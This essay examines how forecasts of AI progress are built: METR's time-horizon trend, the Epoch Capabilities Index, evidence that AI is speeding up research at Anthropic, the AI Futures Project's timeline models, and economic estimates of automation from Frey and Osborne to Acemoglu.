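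In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the test, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks made recent progress look faster:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
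| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. Both columns show faster growth in recent years. But the fall from 165 to 131 days comes mostly from the change in tasks, because the models were largely the same. The revision lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its 95 percent interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so "about every four months" is a fair but approximate summary of growth since 2023.

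By then the best models were also close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's estimate for that model was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

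METR published a successor to the original task set in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new set, which includes tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended work. Some abilities measured on it are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

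### Extending the trend to a month of work

A forecaster might want to know when a model will have a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 167/16, or about 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). This growth would take about 13.5 months at four months per doubling, and about 24 months at seven months per doubling.

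The same calculation with the ends of the confidence interval gives a much wider range:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

If the trend is extended from May 2026, when METR published the estimate, the forecast date could be anywhere from November 2026 to November 2028. Uncertainty about the starting point matters about as much as uncertainty about the growth rate. With a doubling time of four months, the two ends of the estimate's interval give dates 11 months apart, while changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the central forecast by 10 months.

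The forecast also depends on the success rate required. Starting from 4 hours, the 80% time horizon must double 5.4 times to reach a month, which takes about 22 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one. That is 8 to 14 months longer than at a 50% success rate.

Naam cites a more recent estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This range fits the trend in task length, since six months of growth from 16 hours would give 29 hours at the slower rate and 45 at the faster one. But Todd made his estimate by extending a trend in Anthropic's internal capability index, so it does little to confirm the trend in task length.

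### How much depends on METR's choices

Human timing data is weakest for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. It had no valid timings for 29 percent of all tasks, often because too few people succeeded. METR acknowledges the problem and has been adding long tasks to reduce it. The January revision helped somewhat, lowering the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

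Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. How much this matters depends on the kind of error it causes. If all of METR's human times are three times too long, so is every model's horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. At four months per doubling, a forecaster would then expect models to reach any given horizon about six months before they do. An error that grows with the length of the task is worse, because it changes the doubling time. METR can't easily rule out such an error while so many of the long tasks lack human timings.

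Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption in METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans is an equal step in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed 26 models with a flexible curve that let the data determine the size of each step, and it predicted results not used to fit it better than the original method did. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose at all. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

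This could account for some of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 a horizon of 40, so the best models crossed the flat stretch while the doubling time seemed to shorten. A modest gain in ability would have produced a large jump in the horizon. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since progress also sped up on measures that don't use human time.

### How the ECI combines different tests

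The ECI is one of those measures. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Exam boards use it to compare students who sat different papers. In its common two-parameter form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

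The model's ability is θ and the benchmark's difficulty is *b*. When they are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The value *a* describes how sharply scores rise with ability around that point.

For example, suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and *a* is 0.1 for both. A model with an ability of 130 should score 73 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. A model at 150 should score 95 and 50 percent, and a model at 160 should score 98 and 73 percent. The easy benchmark barely distinguishes the two stronger models, whose scores differ by 3 points on it and by 23 points on the hard one.

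Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best match all the published scores. Epoch AI can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share no benchmark, as long as a chain of other models, each tested on both an older and a newer benchmark, connects them.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so the recent gain of 14 points a year is about 70 percent of the difference between those two models. Nguyen and Fithian see the arbitrary units as a drawback that comes with combining many benchmarks, since a point on the index has no meaning outside it.

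The time horizon helps show what a gain in ECI points means. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Naam. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023. So the index can rise linearly while the length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. The two measures aren't fully independent, because both rely heavily on programming and other work that a computer can check.

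### Which curve to extend

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity on a particular date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different predictions of where it levels off.

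That comparison ended only six months after the first reasoning models came out, too soon to show much about their effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used another year of results. It covered four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line on the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon is growing exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

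Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen over time, from a gentle one to a hyperbola. A flexible curve will nearly always match past data better than a rigid one, even if it predicts badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the results up to an early date, checked its predictions against later results, then added one more result and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the average size of the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by counting only record-setting models, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

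Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. For these, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

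Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so the tests couldn't identify one correct curve. This hardly matters for a forecast of a few months. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon reaches a working month after 12 months, compared with 13.5 months if the doubling time stays fixed. Data from the first year would barely distinguish the two cases, but after 40 months the horizon is about eight years of human work with a fixed doubling time and infinite with a shrinking one.

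Forecasters therefore need a reason to prefer one curve, as well as a good fit. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect slower growth. It estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once the share is large, the training can grow only about as fast as total computing power, so the post predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI may speed up AI research, which METR examined at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

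### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Even a well-measured trend might give forecasters little information about ordinary jobs. METR's original tasks have complete instructions, are done alone, and can be scored by a program. Witkin adds that few of them penalize mistakes or require a model to use scarce resources well, and concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

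METR accepts much of the criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score, since code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs. But it defends the trend, because it found similar exponential growth in other domains, from very different starting levels. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

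The November tests support METR's claim about growth, but also its critics' point that clean tasks have limits. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar gap in Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work, where the six models that fell short included the two with the highest ECI scores.

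METR has also measured ability in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent gain in speed. Six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The metric counts partial progress and needs no pass mark, but METR considers the human cost figure very uncertain.

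Records from inside AI companies cover tasks that are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

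These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. Placing each group of tasks at the geometric middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's curve gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubles every five months, which is not far from METR's rate, but it is much shorter than on METR's trend. The 80% time horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's figures for tasks that were unclear or impossible, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 minutes for Google. Extending METR's trend would give values 33 and 41 times as high.

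Part of that gap comes from whose hours are counted. An expert who knows a project can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed, so a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one hour at OpenAI. Messier work would then have to account for the remaining three- or fourfold gap.

The slower growth at 80% success in OpenAI's data is harder to dismiss, although researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar because unreliability is the main weakness of generative AI. METR replies that its own 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If the difference in OpenAI's data is real, extending the 50% trend will give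 too early a date for companies to leave such work to AI without checking it.

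## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A forecaster who extends a trend in AI capability assumes that progress will continue at much the same rate, driven by the same things as before. If AI systems are taking over part of the research that improves them, progress will be faster than the trend, unless something else the research needs, such as chips for experiments, runs short. For example, if the pace doubled, METR's time horizon would reach a working month in less than seven months instead of 13.5.

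### When a speed-up sustains itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), a rough research update by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether that acceleration could sustain itself. Better AI does more research, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more work. The acceleration sustains itself only if each gain speeds up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down.

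A simple version of this condition needs two numbers. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips. Each time it doubles the efficiency of its AI, it gets *G* times as much research done per month, but the next doubling requires *D* times as much research. Each doubling then takes *D*/*G* times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if *G* is greater than *D*. Here are three cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

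| Case | *G* | *D* | Length of the first three doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas get harder slowly | 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9 and 6.8 months |
| Ideas get harder quickly | 2 | 2.5 | 12, 15 and 18.8 months |
| Ideas get harder slowly, but research needs experiments too | 1.41 | 1.5 | 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months |

If ideas get harder slowly and nothing else interferes, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so a real process would have to hit some limit first. Experiments can change the result completely. If they matter as much as researchers' work, and the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the work raises output by only √2, or 1.41, and progress slows down. (More efficient AI may also make experiments cheaper, which would push *G* back up.)

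AI does part of the research in all three cases, so evidence that AI speeds up research doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing.

### How much AI helps researchers

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or a team's work. The most direct way to measure it is to have people do some tasks with AI and others without. METR tried this with software developers and measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but called its data unreliable in February (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't time people properly when they ran several AI agents at once.

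Survey estimates are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold speed-up, but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks they may have been thinking of its earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that their median estimate in February 2026 was 2x with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model estimated their uplift at about 12x.

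These numbers are hard to take literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be no worse off giving up AI if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt thought this very unlikely and estimated the real uplift at about 1.6x, according to Todd.

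Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR considers the October figure very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

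Counting code avoids relying on people's opinions, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies AI has more than doubled productivity, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

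The disagreement partly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other research work. If coding and other work each contribute half of a researcher's output, and more of one can partly replace the other, eight times as much code produces about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. If the other work is a strict bottleneck, most of the extra code adds nothing.

### METR's study of Anthropic

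METR's November study avoids some of these problems by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

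METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

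The estimate relies on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which outsiders can't test. Anthropic's earlier system card for Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

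The result also depends on what METR compares the past year with. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was about a third slower than the industry's usual frontier pace, catching up would exaggerate the acceleration. But METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading estimate.

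METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute is still growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, can't explain why it has lasted.

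According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, although their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to an earlier acceleration, are a less likely explanation because the first ones came out about a year before the acceleration METR measured.

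Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other companies go faster too. METR and Anthropic researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The public therefore has a measurement of the speed-up with wide margins, and mostly has to take on trust a guess about its cause.

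METR says its conclusion could be wrong in either direction. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates have recently risen further.

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version it said that it might have passed that point, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's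 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Public records of discoveries offer evidence that companies cannot redact. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), another METR research note, by Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines whether language models have raised the rate of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. It came out before that autumn's Navier–Stokes, 3-SAT and Riemann results, the most striking discoveries of the year, so its data don't include them. Even a clear increase in discoveries would be indirect evidence about AI research, since a model can be very good at proofs without being good at improving its successor.

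### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from researchers' ideas. Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and better methods add a tenfold gain, so effective compute grows 50-fold. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 2,500-fold. If compute still grew only fivefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 500-fold, and so improve about 2.7 times as fast as before (log₁₀ 500 ≈ 2.7). Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

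Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are equally important, and experiments don't speed up, the uplift to labour has to be the square of the gain in research output, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. This is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported.

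The match does not count for much, because METR considers the employees' figure very weak evidence and Cotra's depends on a deliberately simple model. The same reasoning can count against METR's guess. If the true uplift is 3, better methods would arrive only 1.7 times as fast under the simple model (√3 ≈ 1.7). With compute growing at its old rate, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, and AI would explain less than half of the doubling. So either uplift has risen far above the 1.6 that Greenblatt estimated in the spring of 2026, or much of the acceleration has another cause, or AI helps in ways this model leaves out.

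### Turning uplift into dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has the best-known model for turning such evidence into a forecast. The AI Futures Model first estimates when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To do this, the model calculates how much effective compute such a system needs and projects when developers will reach that amount. Its later stages cover the automation of research itself.

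The group originally set the requirement by extending METR's time horizon. However, nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives: AI companies' revenue and the uplift that AI gives their programmers. Each author weights the three methods differently. The methods produced quite similar dates, but the authors' median dates for an automated coder differed: November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

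The preferred method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed interval. The 1 is subtracted because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

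The table shows how much the date depends on each estimate:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Anthropic's surveys suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after an adjustment for the unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but this affects the estimated doubling time only if the degree of exaggeration changes. For example, if they always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1, the growth rate is still correct. The exaggeration could easily have changed, though, because each survey asked about a new model, and employees may exaggerate more when a model impresses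 them.

### The November 2026 forecast

The group changed its forecast within days of METR's study. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is roughly 80 percent of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's informal range.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman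 AI researcher before 2029.

The group used several methods, including these:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
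| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Several of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so a mistake in either would shift all of those methods' dates in the same direction.

The model had given the speed-up a low probability, as its authors acknowledge. Even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Someone who trusted that version would start with odds of about 24 to 1 against such a speed-up. To bring the odds to even, METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The result is a guess with wide margins of error, so it is probably too uncertain to shift the odds that far.

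The paper concludes instead that its model was wrong, which may well be right, but it could not establish why. This makes the February 2027 date especially fragile, because it comes from a small and unusual set of runs of a model that had just failed an important test. The predicted date moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts that progress will probably be much faster in 2027, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat less than 50 percent.

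### Judgement, chips and other companies

For the forecast to come true, AI has to get better at choosing research projects as well as carrying them out. Most of the measured progress is in work with a clear score. For example, Anthropic tests each new model by having it speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But a person chose that problem and decided how to score it, and models did badly when METR had them design evaluations.

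Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that this will change soon. According to McCandlish, METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People therefore still provide much of the judgement, and if AI is slow to acquire it, they will become the bottleneck as the rest of the work speeds up.

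It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond Anthropic. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra model as having high self-improvement capabilities, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. Both statements suggest that Anthropic isn't alone, but neither includes an estimate of acceleration comparable to METR's. OpenAI's internal records provide mixed evidence, since its agents' 80% time horizon barely rose between March and October.

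Chips could be a harder limit than judgement, because AI can't produce more of them just by reasoning faster. In Cotra's simple model, a company whose AI multiplied its research labour a hundredfold would get only ten times as much research done if it had the same chips for experiments. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

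## How are forecasts of AI's economic effects built?

Even if AI doubles the pace of its own development, its effect on the wider economy depends on how much work the new systems do outside the laboratory and what that work is worth. Some economists expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth, while one growth model projects that the world economy will grow by more than 20 percent a year. Forecasters produce these estimates by scoring jobs on whether AI could affect them, by calculating what the affected work is worth, or by asking experts.

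### Scoring jobs and tasks

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. At a workshop, machine-learning researchers helped them label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. For each occupation, they took nine ratings from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve, covering abilities they thought would be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They fitted a statistical model to the ratings and labels of the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated.

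*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) explains that "high risk" meant a probability above 70 percent. The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers in occupations above that threshold, not an estimate of how many jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne were judging what would become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, and they left out wages, regulation and whether employers would want the machines. *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018) still describes these jobs as "at risk of automation", a phrase that many readers took as a forecast of unemployment.

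The number also depends on treating everyone in an occupation alike. Suppose 100 people work as clerks, and the model gives clerks a probability of 80 percent. All 100 then count as high risk. If 80 of them also spend much of the week calming angry customers, a method that looks at what each person does might count only 20. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used survey data on individual workers' tasks and put 14 percent of jobs at high risk. Its figure for the United States was 10 percent, according to the New Statesman. Seven years after the original paper, Frey told the magazine that he still considered it "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

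Later employment data fit the ranking of occupations by risk better than they fit the alarm about job losses. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew in every country, but by 6 percent in high-risk occupations and 18 percent in low-risk ones. Workers with little education were concentrated in high-risk occupations, yet their employment rate didn't fall relative to other groups, largely because their numbers were shrinking. The OECD used its own risk scores, so its results test the general approach more than the 47 percent estimate.

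Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's automation-risk scores with US employment and wage data from 2019 to 2024. High-risk and moderate-risk occupations did worse on employment than low-risk ones, and wages rose in all three groups. The pandemic also hurt many low-paid occupations during this period, for reasons unrelated to computers. But Frey and Osborne were wrong about what would limit automation. They expected creative and social work to stay out of reach for a decade or two, but when researchers scored occupations by what people use Microsoft's Copilot for, writing, editing and programming were among the most affected. Occupations with high scores on that measure gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024.

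Later researchers mostly score tasks. In the best-known version, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and as half exposed if that would need extra software built around the model. Eloundou and colleagues found that a language model alone could speed up about 15 percent of US workers' tasks this much, and that extra software would raise the share to between 47 and 56 percent.

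Exposure isn't the same as displacement, because the same exposure score is compatible with job cuts, stable employment or hiring. An occupation might have ten tasks that each fill a tenth of the week, with three directly exposed, four exposed only with extra software and three not exposed. Tasks that need extra software count half, so the occupation's exposure is 50 percent (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4). If all seven exposed tasks now take half as long, each worker saves 35 percent of the week. The employer could keep output constant with 35 percent fewer people, or keep everyone and produce 54 percent more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). If lower prices raise demand by more than 54 percent, it will hire.

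Economists don't seem to treat exposure as a forecast of job losses either. Karger and colleagues asked them which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and Eloundou's exposure scores. The economists expected the strongest growth in personal care and health, and decline among clerks, machine operators and assemblers. They were more pessimistic about blue-collar than white-collar work, although language models affect office tasks far more.

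### Adding up the cost savings

Exposure scores become a growth forecast once someone attaches money to them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, does this with a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If AI affects the economy by making particular tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) is roughly the share of the economy those tasks make up, multiplied by the average saving on them. Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimates the gain over ten years like this:

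1. AI can affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by wages. This comes from Eloundou's scores.
2. Employers will find it worth automating 23 percent of those within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks, the average of a 40 percent saving in an experiment on writing and a 14 percent gain in a study of customer support.
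4. Labour is only about 53 percent of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent, or less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered easy-to-learn tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks.

The arithmetic is sound, and anyone who rejects the answer has to reject an input. All of them now look low. The exposure scores describe GPT-4. The 23 percent is for vision systems that a company had to build and train for one purpose, while a language model can do many different tasks with little setup, and its price for a given level of ability has fallen steeply. The savings come from people using early chatbots as assistants, not from agents that finish a task by themselves. Here is the same calculation with larger inputs:

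| Case | Tasks AI can affect | Share worth automating | Saving on labour | Productivity gain in ten years | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Every input doubled | 39.8% | 46% | 54% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| AI halves the labour cost of 40% of tasks | 50% | 80% | 50% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| AI does everything for nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 4.4% |

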